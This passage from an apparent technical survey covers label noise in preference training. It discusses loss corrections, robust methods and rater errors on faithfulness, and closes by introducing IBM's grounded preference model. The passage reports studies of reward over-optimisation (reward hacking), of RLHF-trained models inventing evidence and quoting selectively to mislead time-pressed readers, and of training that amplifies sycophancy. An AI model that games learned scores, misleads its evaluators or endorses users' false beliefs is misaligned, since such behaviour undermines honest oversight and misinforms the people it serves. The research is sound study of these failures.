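$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p$$

As long as fewer than half the labels flip, $\tilde p$ stays on the same side of 50% as $p$. If exactly half flip, every pair looks like a tie, and if more than half flip, the worse answer is labelled as preferred more often than the better one.

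Flipped labels shrink the gaps for strong preferences the most. If 20% of labels are flipped, a unanimous preference appears as 80%, so no observed gap in log-odds can exceed 1.39. A 99% preference has a true gap of 4.60 but an observed gap of 1.35, and a 90% preference falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A policy trained on these labels would learn little difference between an answer that 1% of people prefer and one that 10% prefer.

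### Correcting the loss when the flip rate is known

The DPO loss for a preference pair is $\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin between the chosen and the rejected answer. Swapping the label changes the loss to $\ell(-m)$. If each label has probability $\varepsilon$ of being swapped, the pair's expected loss is $(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts its analysis from the gradient of this mixture.

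To undo the flips, we need a replacement loss $\hat\ell$ whose average over noisy labels equals the original loss on clean ones:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell(-m) = \ell(m), \qquad (1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(-m) + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell(m) = \ell(-m)$$

Multiplying the first equation by $1-\varepsilon$, the second by $\varepsilon$, and subtracting gives

$$\hat\ell(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1 - 2\varepsilon} = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

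The last step holds because $\ell(-m) - \ell(m) = m$ for the logistic loss. In 2024, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed rDPO, which corrects for a known flip rate.

At a margin of 0.3, the ordinary loss is 0.55 if the label is correct and 0.85 if it is swapped. If 20% of labels are swapped ($\varepsilon = 0.2$), the corrected losses are 0.45 and 0.95. Their average, weighted 80% and 20%, is 0.55, the same as the ordinary loss on the correct label.

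The correction is right on average, but it makes the effect of each label larger and more erratic. It multiplies the difference between the two possible losses by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.67 at 20% flips and 5 at 40%. The extra term also rewards a wider margin without limit. When many raters have judged each pair, the losing votes limit the margin. But most datasets have one label per pair, and a model flexible enough to memorise the labels can keep lowering the corrected loss by widening every margin, including those of the flipped pairs.

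Developers also have to guess $\varepsilon$. If they assume a rate $e$, the corrected loss fits a preference share of $(\tilde p - e)/(1 - 2e)$. For the pair with an observed share of 74%, this gives:

| Assumed flip rate | Share the loss fits | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary DPO) | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% (the true rate) | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 26% or more | 100% or more | No finite value |

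If the assumed rate of wrong labels is too low, training corrects only part of the damage they cause. Overestimating the rate is worse because the policy learns a stronger preference than the raters had. If the assumed rate is above 26%, the loss for this pair has no minimum.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), a more cautious alternative, uses label smoothing. Its loss is $(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$, so it treats each label as only probably right. On the same pair, it shrinks the gap further, from 1.05 to 0.59. But it gives every pair a finite target margin. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the best margin for a pair with a single label is 1.39.

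Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, after flipping 30% of the labels. Both cDPO and rDPO did better than DPO, with win rates of 60.5% and 62.1% against 56.8%, as scored by a GPT judge. With Qwen3-4B, cDPO was barely ahead of DPO (46.9% against 46.3%), while rDPO reached 50.4%.

### Hedging when the flip rate is unknown

Distributionally robust methods define a range of labels close to the recorded ones and train on the worst case in that range, so they don't need an estimate of how often labels are flipped. If the range is too wide, the policy learns little even from correct labels.

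Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the idea only to the preference for each pair, not to the prompts and answers. Their method, DPO-PRO, requires a soft label $q$, such as the share of raters who chose the first answer or a probability from a language model judge. It then trains on the value within $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ of $q$ that gives the current policy the highest loss, where $\rho$ sets the width of the range.

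When $\rho = 0.1$, a share of 90% can move by about 9 points, so the policy trains as if 81% had preferred the answer it favours. A share of 60% can move by about 15 points, which puts the worst case at 45%, below an even split. The policy then does best by expressing no preference, as it does for any share between about 35% and 65%. With an ordinary yes-or-no label, $q$ is 0 or 1, the range has zero width, and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. DPO-PRO can therefore help a developer with one human label per pair only if the developer smooths the labels first.

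Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO with Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated answers, and mixed flips into the soft labels. At 30% flips, DPO did slightly better than every setting of DPO-PRO, both with a preference model as judge (28.2% against at most 27.8%) and with GPT-4o-mini (36.2% against at most 35.2%). Dr. DPO, an earlier robust method, beat both. At 60% flips, the best setting of DPO-PRO led DPO by about 2 points under either judge. But at that level a true 90% preference appears as 42%, so the labels favour the worse answer, and a method that learns less from them will do less harm. The paper's general claim of better robustness rests more on this extreme case than on the realistic case of 30% flips.

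DPO-PRO looks better in a second test, on a public health task, but the results are harder to interpret. Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions for deciding which mothers in an Indian health programme should get a live phone call. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons and DPO won 45.0%. Without flipped labels, DPO-PRO won only 35.3% and DPO won 55.0%. Robustness can explain why a method loses less when labels get worse, but not why DPO-PRO's win rate rose by nearly 29 percentage points.

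For longer rankings, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, assume that the list of answers is sound and that its order may be wrong. Their loss is a mixture:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{rob}} = (1-\rho)\,\ell_{\mathrm{PL}}(\text{observed order}) + \rho\,\max_{\text{orders}} \ell_{\mathrm{PL}}$$

Here $\ell_{\mathrm{PL}}$ is the Plackett-Luce loss. The worst order is always the reverse of the policy's own ranking, so sorting the scores finds it without trying every order, of which there are 40,320 for eight answers. For the three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the observed order has a loss of 0.72 and the reversed order 3.72. At $\rho = 0.05$ the robust loss is 0.87. With only two answers, the robust loss matches cDPO's whenever the policy agrees with the label.

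Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback lists of four answers and corrupted the rankings in two ways. Near-tie corruption swapped the two neighbouring answers with the closest ratings, while top-rank corruption moved a worse answer into first place. They compared the trained policy's rankings with the clean ones using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

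| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| 40% with a near-tie swapped | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| 100% with a near-tie swapped | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| 40% with a wrong top answer | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| 100% with a wrong top answer | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

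The robust loss clearly beat the plain list loss only when every list had the wrong answer on top. Even then, the policy put only about 57% of pairs in the right order (τ = 0.146), up from 55% with the plain loss. Under milder damage the gains in τ were below 0.01, and at $\rho = 0.10$ the robust loss did worse than the plain one in every row. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that $\rho$ needs tuning, but a developer who doesn't know how bad the labels are has little basis for choosing a value. Moving from pairs to lists made a larger and more consistent difference than using the robust loss.

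### Weighting tokens instead of pairs

A rejected answer is seldom wrong in every word. If an answer says that the capital of Australia is Sydney because it is the largest city, the claim about Sydney's size is correct. Zhu and colleagues therefore give each position in a pair its own weight. PORT ranks the probabilities of all the tokens in a training batch, so that every token has a percentile, and compares the percentiles of the two tokens at the same position in the chosen and rejected answers:

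$$w_t = 1.5 \, e^{-0.3\,(F_{l,t} - F_{w,t})}$$

PORT lowers the weight when the policy ranks the rejected token far above the chosen one, because this suggests that the label is wrong. For example, the weight is 1.25 when the rejected token is at the 90th percentile and the chosen one is at the 30th, but 1.80 when the two are reversed.

This assumes that the policy's own probabilities can identify which labels are wrong. They might identify a flipped label, but a correct label that contradicts the policy's existing tendencies produces the same pattern, and such pairs are often the ones worth training on. The theoretical support is also conditional, because for uniform flips, the sufficient condition in Zhu and colleagues' proof fails at the start of training and holds only once the policy separates most clean pairs well.

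The results are nevertheless the strongest among the newer methods. The table shows tests on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where one model judged whether answers were safe and a GPT model judged which answers won.

| Labels flipped | Safe answers, DPO | Safe answers, PORT | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, PORT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 56% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| 30% | 42% | 55% | 56.8% | 67.6% |
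| 40% | 38% | 53% | 53.4% | 65.9% |

PORT's lead over the best competing method was much smaller, at 2 points of safety for the two lower flip rates and 5 points for the highest. When the flipped labels were mainly on pairs of similar quality, PORT's win rate was 62.5% and DPO's was 53.5%. On AlpacaFarm with 30% of labels flipped, PORT beat every other method with LLaMA2-7B, but with Qwen3-4B, SamS, a method that selects training samples, had a slightly higher win rate (53.8% against 53.6%).

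Two features of the experiment make these figures harder to interpret. If a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels were already wrong, flipping another 20% at random would bring the total to 35%, and flipping 40% would bring it to 45%, close to random labelling. The constants above also limit PORT's weights to between 1.11 and 2.02. Every token therefore counts for more than it does in DPO, typically about 50% more, which has much the same effect as raising $\beta$ by half. Some of the gain may come from this increase, and a DPO run with a larger $\beta$ would help to show how much.

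### When the models behind the method are wrong

Training can also go wrong even when the labels are perfect. PPO depends on a preference model that may misrepresent raters' preferences, and DPO depends on a reference model that may differ from whatever wrote the answers in the dataset. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods so that only one of these models has to be correct.

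They estimate how often the policy's answers would beat the reference model's. One way is to ask a preference model $\hat g$ for the chance that one answer beats another. A second is to reuse the recorded choices $z$, giving more weight to answers that the policy is more likely to write than the reference model. The doubly robust estimate takes the first and corrects it with the second:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{a=1}^{2} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y_a)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{a=1}^{2}(-1)^{a-1}\,\frac{\pi(y_a \mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_a \mid x)}\,\big[z - \hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big]$$

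The last bracket is the preference model's error on a recorded pair. If the preference model predicts a 70% chance that raters choose the first answer, but they chose it 60% of the time, the errors average −0.10, and the second term subtracts the excess. If the preference model is right, the errors average zero, so wrong weights do not bias the estimate. The weights can become very large when the reference model rarely gives an answer, so Xu and colleagues clip them.

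They report better results than existing methods, and their proofs don't require the Bradley-Terry model. But the guarantee covers wrong models and assumes that labels reflect what raters really prefer, so it doesn't establish a gain at any rate of flipped labels. Random flips would bias the estimates. With an accurate reference model and 20% of labels flipped, a policy that truly wins 70% of the time would get an estimated win rate of 62%. The estimates would still rank competing policies correctly, but the differences between them would shrink to 60% of their true size, so the KL penalty would be larger relative to those differences.

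### How much noise training can absorb

Im and Li study how often a policy trained on noisy pairs ranks new pairs correctly. They count an error whenever the policy's margin has the wrong sign, and they analyse DPO and two related losses, IPO (a squared loss) and SLiC (a hinge loss). They focus on the first part of training, before the loss nears zero, because developers usually fine-tune for only a few passes over the data.

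The theorem assumes that the model's internal vectors for the prompts form two clusters, with one answer correct for the first cluster and the other answer correct for the second. If the clusters are tight and far apart and there are enough examples, the error rate stays close to zero until the flip rate $\varepsilon$ approaches 50%. If the clusters overlap, accuracy starts to fall much sooner, and the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. Compared with clean labels, this factor is 2.8 at 20% flips, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

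One test of this used statements that a model might make about itself. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two sides of "willingness to make acausal trades" were 18.3 units apart in the model's internal space, while those of "desire to remove safety precautions" were only 5.1 apart. Accuracy on the first behaviour held up to a higher share of flipped labels, while accuracy on the second soon began to decline steadily. The pattern was the same for all three losses. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated both behaviours more widely and withstood noise better, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them less and withstood noise less well.

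A developer can measure this separation before training, and Im and Li suggest switching to a noise-aware loss when it is small. However, their theorem covers only single-token answers, whereas a chat answer may run to hundreds of tokens. It also assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar kinds of request. The result still helps explain why developers get useful policies from datasets with so many bad labels, and why those labels affect subtle distinctions first.

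### Near-certain preferences

Clean labels can cause trouble of their own when raters almost all agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preferences between A and B and between B and C determine the preference between A and C:

$$\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}} = \frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} \times \frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}$$

Suppose raters choose A over B with probability 0.99 and B over C with probability 0.01. The odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, which multiply to 1, so the implied probability of choosing A over C is 0.50. If the first probability rises to 0.999, its odds become 999 to 1, and the implied probability rises to 0.91. A change of less than one percentage point for a pair the raters judged therefore changes the implied probability for a pair they never judged by 41 points.

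Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, proved that when two preferences determine a third, the third's sensitivity to changes in them grows without limit as they approach certainty. When the first two are 0.99 and 0.01, the third changes about 25 times as fast as the first. At 0.6 and 0.4, the third and first change at nearly the same rate. This happens because the logistic curve flattens near 0 and 1, where a large difference in score barely changes the probability. Two preference models can therefore fit the same training data equally well and disagree completely about a new comparison.

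To see whether a trained policy behaves this way, Xu and Kankanhalli used DPO to give Llama-3-8B-Instruct opinions about dogs, cats and birds. They fixed one preference at 0.99, varied a second from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and gave no data on the third. They asked each trained model about the missing pair 200 times. A small change in the training data switched the answer from nearly always one animal to nearly always the other. Some switches occurred outside the regions where the theory predicts them, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attributed to the model's existing biases and the difficulty of optimisation.

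Near-certain preferences are common where they matter most, as when almost every rater rejects an answer that helps with a crime. Softening them with smoothed labels makes the model's other predictions steadier but weakens what it learns from these preferences. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest keeping strong preferences for models with a narrow safety purpose and softening them for general ones. Longer rankings also make predictions steadier, though they cost more to collect. Overestimating the flip rate makes predictions less steady, because the corrected loss then turns an observed 74% preference into 98%.

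### When the learned score rises and quality falls

Even small, rare errors in a preference model can do damage, because optimisation steers the language model towards answers that the preference model overrates. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers. The reference model usually gives an ordinary one, sometimes a good one, and once in a thousand times a bad one that the preference model overrates.

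| Answer | Probability under the reference model | True quality | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Good | 9.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Overrated | 0.1% | 0 | 4 |

The formula for the optimal policy gives the averages at each strength of the KL penalty:

| Penalty strength β | Average learned score | Average true quality | Share of overrated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.1% |
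| 1 | 1.28 | 1.21 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 1.16 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 3.92 | 0.07 | 96% |

At first both columns rise, because the policy moves from ordinary answers to good ones. As the penalty weakens further, the learned score keeps rising while true quality collapses, so a developer who looked only at the learned score would pick the last row. This is over-optimisation, which is how reward hacking usually develops in preference training.

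Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured reward overoptimisation in 2022 by using a large preference model in place of human judgement and training policies against smaller models that imitated it. The smaller models' scores kept rising after the large model's score had peaked and begun to fall. In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in DPO, which uses log-ratios instead of a learned score. Because DPO trains on fixed pairs, it produces no new answers during training that might expose errors in those log-ratios. Likelihood displacement can make the decline worse.

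More recent experiments show learned scores rising without a clear improvement in outside judgements, although the experiments don't trace the whole curve. In a further test by Wu and colleagues, the policy generated its own answers during training and a fixed preference model ranked them. With lists of four answers and no hedging, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 gained 261.5 points on that preference model's scale, but GPT-4 preferred its answers to the dataset's 5.9% of the time, the same as before training. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 467 points. Its wins under GPT-4 fell from 24.6% to 23.8%, although its wins and ties together rose from 42.6% to 45.9%.

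A small amount of hedging improved both measures. At $\rho = 0.02$ the smaller model won 10.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, and at $\rho = 0.05$ the larger one won 28.9%. The robust loss limits how much any one ranking can raise the policy's confidence, which plausibly makes the policy less likely to learn the preference model's mistakes.

Kim and colleagues found a smaller version of the gap in offline training without added flips. One setting of DPO-PRO beat DPO by 32.6% to 29.8% when the judge was the preference model that had supplied the training labels, but DPO was slightly ahead, by 43.8% to 43.2%, when the judge was GPT-4o-mini. Comparisons between methods are therefore least convincing when the judge also supplied the labels.

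### Unfamiliar preferences

Most tests of preference models measure how well they identify the generally better answer, but users want different things. The best explanation for a lawyer may be useless to a teenager. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which the right choice depends on what the prompt asks for.

Language models first wrote four answers to each question, with clear differences in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote four new prompts, each best suited to a different answer. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. Two paraphrases of every prompt test whether rewording changes the ranking. The benchmark has 1,097 such sets, covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

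Zhou and Li tested whether 24 reward models could pick the answer whose style suited the prompt. When the right answer appeared with three other well-written ones, the best model picked it 49.27% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. On single pairs, the best score was 69.97%, against 50% for guessing.

The DPO version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, chose the correct option out of four 31.1% of the time when its log-ratios were used as scores. A preference model of the same family and size did so 39.3% of the time. Both did poorly, but the scores implied by DPO generalised less well to unfamiliar preferences than those of the explicitly trained preference model.

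A model's score also depends on how the developer asks for a verdict. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 43.8% as a verifier and 20.0% when it rated each answer separately. The 20.0% score is below chance, probably because separate ratings often tie and the benchmark counts a tie as a failure.

Language models wrote the benchmark's prompts to fit particular answers, and those answers count as correct. Other models checked the results, and people inspected a random 20%. The benchmark therefore measures whether a preference model follows a stated preference about style, and is weak evidence of how well it handles preferences that users don't state.

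### Errors that repeat

Noise corrections work because random errors cancel out over many pairs. Even corrections that allow for more flipped labels on close pairs rely on the assumption that raters favour the better answer on average. This assumption fails when raters share a mistaken habit.

Suppose that on one kind of question, 70% of raters choose a fluent wrong answer over a plain correct one, so the correct answer's observed share is 30%. A developer who assumes that 20% of labels were flipped at random would apply the correction and fit a share of $(0.30 - 0.20)/0.60$, or about 17%. The score gap in favour of the wrong answer would grow from 0.85 to 1.61. With smoothing or hedging, the policy would be less sure of the wrong answer but would still prefer it. Collecting more labels from the same raters would only confirm the mistake. A developer can't tell this error from a real preference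 using the labels alone, so correcting it takes other evidence, such as the source the answer should be based on.

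## What human raters miss when they do not check the source

Human rankings only weakly reflect faithfulness. Raters overlook many unsupported claims even with the source in front of them, and they overlook more when an answer sounds confident. A preference model trained on such rankings can learn to score unfaithful answers above faithful ones.

### How missed errors reverse a preference

Suppose raters compare two summaries of an article. One is faithful. The other is more polished but contains a claim that the article doesn't support. Raters who notice the claim choose the faithful summary 95% of the time, and raters who miss it choose the faithful summary 30% of the time. If a share $c$ of the raters notice, the faithful summary wins with probability

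$$p = 0.95\,c + 0.30\,(1-c)$$

If a fifth of the raters notice that the polished summary is unfaithful, the faithful one wins only 43% of comparisons, and its Bradley-Terry score is 0.28 points lower. The polished summary scores higher whenever fewer than about 31% of raters notice.

Extra labels make the wrong order more certain here, whereas random flips would only have narrowed the faithful summary's lead. When a fifth of the raters notice the error, the faithful summary wins a majority of 25 labels about one time in four by chance, but it almost never wins a majority of 2,500.

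### Confident wording hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected 900 answers to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers marked each answer for ten kinds of error, and a separate group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Unfaithful and false statements lowered it much less, even though this analysis counted only errors crowdworkers had noticed.

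In a second experiment, hidden instructions made some answers cautious and others authoritative. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 answers, and the three researchers carefully checked 300 of them. The table shows the share of answers that each group marked as wrong.

| Style of answer | Unfaithful, crowdworkers | Unfaithful, researchers | False, crowdworkers | False, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
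| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, and crowdworkers marked the fewest in them. Even if all their marks were correct, crowdworkers caught only about a third of the unfaithful answers in the ordinary style and 13% in the assertive style. In the example of the two summaries, a detection rate of a third would barely keep the faithful summary ahead, and a rate of 13% would put it well behind.

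The crowdworkers had what they needed to catch more errors, since the prompts for summaries and product descriptions contained the source and the instructions told them to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. First impressions may partly explain why they didn't. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer written for a different prompt, the raters judged it less factual, although being off-topic doesn't make a statement false.

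The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style themselves, and they were not neutral about their own hypothesis. But the gap is large, and it widens with assertiveness for both kinds of error. Assertive answers also got higher overall ratings (correlation 0.68), so training a policy on these ratings would reward it for sounding confident.

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) also found inconsistencies that human annotators had missed, this time in DeFacto, an older dataset in which people had marked factual inconsistencies in summaries. Of 500 summaries that the original annotators had judged consistent, 128 contained inconsistencies.

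In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers first marked errors in each section of an answer, and GPT-5 searched for more. Medical experts then reviewed 834 sections, nearly all of which were ones where the first raters had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. In 70.3% of cases, the expert judged a section wrong that the first rater had accepted, and in 2.6% the expert accepted a section that the first rater had judged wrong. When professional fact-checkers reviewed the same pool, the figures were 63.6% and 4.8%.

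The first raters' mistakes were mostly omissions, though the way sections were selected exaggerates this imbalance. Nearly half the sections had been flagged only by GPT-5, and in those a first rater could miss an error but could not raise a false alarm. The reviewers were also an imperfect standard, since two fact-checkers who saw the same section disagreed a third of the time, and pairs of medical experts disagreed 19% of the time.

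### Judging a long passage in three minutes

Raters on a deadline may not read the source properly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. A model chose one of two possible answers and argued for it. Thirty-five experienced readers, hired through a freelancing site, then had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was correct. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. Readers without a time limit had already established the right answers.

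Wen and colleagues trained the model with PPO, once against a preference model built for the task and once against a general one, and ran the test before and after training. Training barely changed the model's accuracy, but it did change how often readers believed the model when it was wrong.

| Preference model | Wrong answers approved before PPO | Wrong answers approved after PPO |
|---|---|---|
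| Built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The trained model invented more convincing evidence, picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to favour a wrong answer, and contradicted itself less often. After it was trained with the task-specific preference model, readers' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

However, the training had a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that neither preference model saw the passage. The policy saw only its opening, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore still reward persuasive answers but could hardly reward correct ones. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training against the general preference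 model with the full passage, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed near chance.

They repaired only one of the two question-answering set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. The version without the passage also showed no reward hacking, so missing text alone does not explain the original result. The original study's first author defended the design by arguing that human judges in earlier research had also lacked the full text. Wen and colleagues' experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. But even before PPO, readers with the passage, an incentive and three minutes approved over 40% of the wrong answers, and the training flaw does not affect that figure.

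### When people prefer a less grounded answer

A rater may also have good reasons to rank a less grounded answer higher. In *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering*, Levonian, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer each of 51 real questions from school mathematics students under three different prompts. The first included no textbook passage, the second included a passage with an instruction to use it only if it was relevant, and the third included an instruction to refer to the passage in the answer. Nine educators and designers of educational technology ranked the answers and judged how closely each followed the textbook.

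Human raters preferred the answers in which use of the textbook was optional. The answers that had to refer to the textbook were the most grounded, but raters liked them no more than answers written without it. Within the preferred group, an answer's rank had almost no correlation with how faithful it seemed ($r = -0.08$).

This doesn't show that the educators made mistakes, because only a third of the retrieved passages were even partly relevant to the question, and an answer that sticks to an irrelevant passage is a poor answer. But relevance did not predict the rankings either, and the raters agreed so little about groundedness that any correlation would have been hard to detect. The educators ranked answers by their usefulness to a student, so the study suggests that a developer cannot infer from a general ranking how faithful an answer is to its source.

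*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin et al., 2026) draws a related distinction between the answers people prefer from an assistant and the answers they would give themselves. People may want a thorough answer from an assistant where they would have written a short or incomplete one. Neither what people prefer nor what they would write shows whether a source supports the answer.

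### How training amplifies a shared bias

A small bias in the labels can become a large bias in the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this effect in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where sycophancy means endorsing a user's false belief instead of correcting it. They assume unlimited comparison data and a preference model that fits those data as well as possible, so any remaining bias comes from what raters prefer.

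Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreement gets a higher average score than correction exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing agreement are positive. Suppose a prompt has one agreeing answer and ten equally likely corrections. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer to each of nine corrections, but only 1% prefer it to the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative. The corrections then have the higher average score, even though most raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine of the ten comparisons.

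Optimisation then magnifies whatever gap in scores the preference model has learned. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores half a point more than every correction. Under the optimal policy from the standard pipeline, the share of agreeing answers rises to 41% when the KL penalty strength $\beta$ is 1, to 54% at 0.5 and to 98% at 0.1. For a model that starts at 1%, the share rises to only 1.6% when $\beta$ is 1, but to 60% at 0.1. The same calculation applies to any trait that raters favour, including confident claims that the source does not support.

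To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public preference models. Agreement scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. They also had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the model wrote more answers, the one they kept was sycophantic more often on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

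Raters might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems supportive, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but did not test this. They suggest that feedback from rules or models could avoid raters' biases. Such feedback may have its own biases, since sycophancy in OLMo 3 also rose after training on pairs that no person had labelled.

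### Giving raters the evidence

DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) was an early attempt to give raters more help. The model attached quotations from web pages to its answers, and raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. DeepMind then trained a preference model on their comparisons. This approach makes the rater's job much shorter, but the rater depends on the model's choice of quotation. The readers in Wen and colleagues' study had trouble with selective quotation even when they could look at the rest of the passage.

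Independent evidence avoids this problem. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators searched for evidence on individual claims from model answers and recorded the passage they relied on. Two new annotators then judged 50 of these claims using the recorded passages, and both matched the original label on 94% of them. Finding the answer from scratch had cost about $7.50 per claim. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because people who read the same misleading passage can all reach the same wrong verdict. But the high agreement suggests that most of the difficulty lies in breaking a long answer into claims and finding the right passage for each.

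Models can find some of the errors that human raters miss. In the study of DeFacto summaries, researchers told a language model to list too many possible errors rather than too few, and people decided which were real. This raised the number of recorded errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131, although the annotators could not settle every case. Cecil and Freedman likewise found that GPT-5 caught errors the first raters had missed, though it also missed some that they had caught.

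In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave the tools to the AI judge itself. They planted factual errors in one of two long answers to the same question. Their system splits each answer into separate claims, rewrites each claim so it makes sense alone, searches the web for support, and gives the results to a language model that picks the better answer. The table shows how often each judge picked the answer without planted errors.

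| Judge | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Non-expert people, when they did not call a tie | 77% | Not tested |

Web search greatly improved the simple judge. The detailed prompt, which has the judge write its own answer before comparing the two responses, achieved most of the same gain without search. People called a tie 18% of the time, so their real success rate was lower than 77%. The experiment doesn't show how well people would do with the same tools. It also tests factuality, not faithfulness to a given source, because the judge checks claims against the web.

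A much cheaper change is to have raters check for specific errors before they give an overall score. Hosking and colleagues found that scores given after these checks reflected the errors more closely. The checks can only help with errors that raters notice.

### What the preference model needs

A preference model can learn faithfulness only if the labels reflect it and the model's input includes the source. Suppose visitors to many museums ask when the museum closes, and the possible answers are always "five" and "six". Careful raters choose whichever time appears on the museum's web page. A preference model that is not given the page receives the same question and the same two answers with conflicting labels. If half the pages say five, the model does best by scoring both answers equally, which gives a loss of 0.69, the same as before training. If 70% say six, it learns to prefer "six"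 for every museum and is wrong about all those that close at five.

Adding the page to the input fixes this only if the raters read it. If they choose the more confident answer regardless of the page, the page does not help predict their choices, and the preference model is trained to score answers by their confidence. Developers can get better labels by paying for claim-by-claim checks against the source. They can also plant errors, as Findeis and colleagues did, which guarantees that the label is correct, although planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make.

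## How a grounded preference model is built and used

Checking answers carefully against a source is expensive, so Tahira Naseem, Guangxuan Xu and their team at IBM Research looked for pairs of answers where they could work out which was better without asking anyone to compare the two. They assembled about 2.5 million such pairs and trained their grounded preference model on them.

IBM's model still learns by ranking. It minimises the same Bradley-Terry loss as the preference models in the standard pipeline, and Rafailov and colleagues also derived DPO from that loss. Unlike the standard preference models, IBM's model trains on pairs built from existing data and model outputs instead of human rankings of answers, and it takes the source as input.

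### Four ways to make a pair

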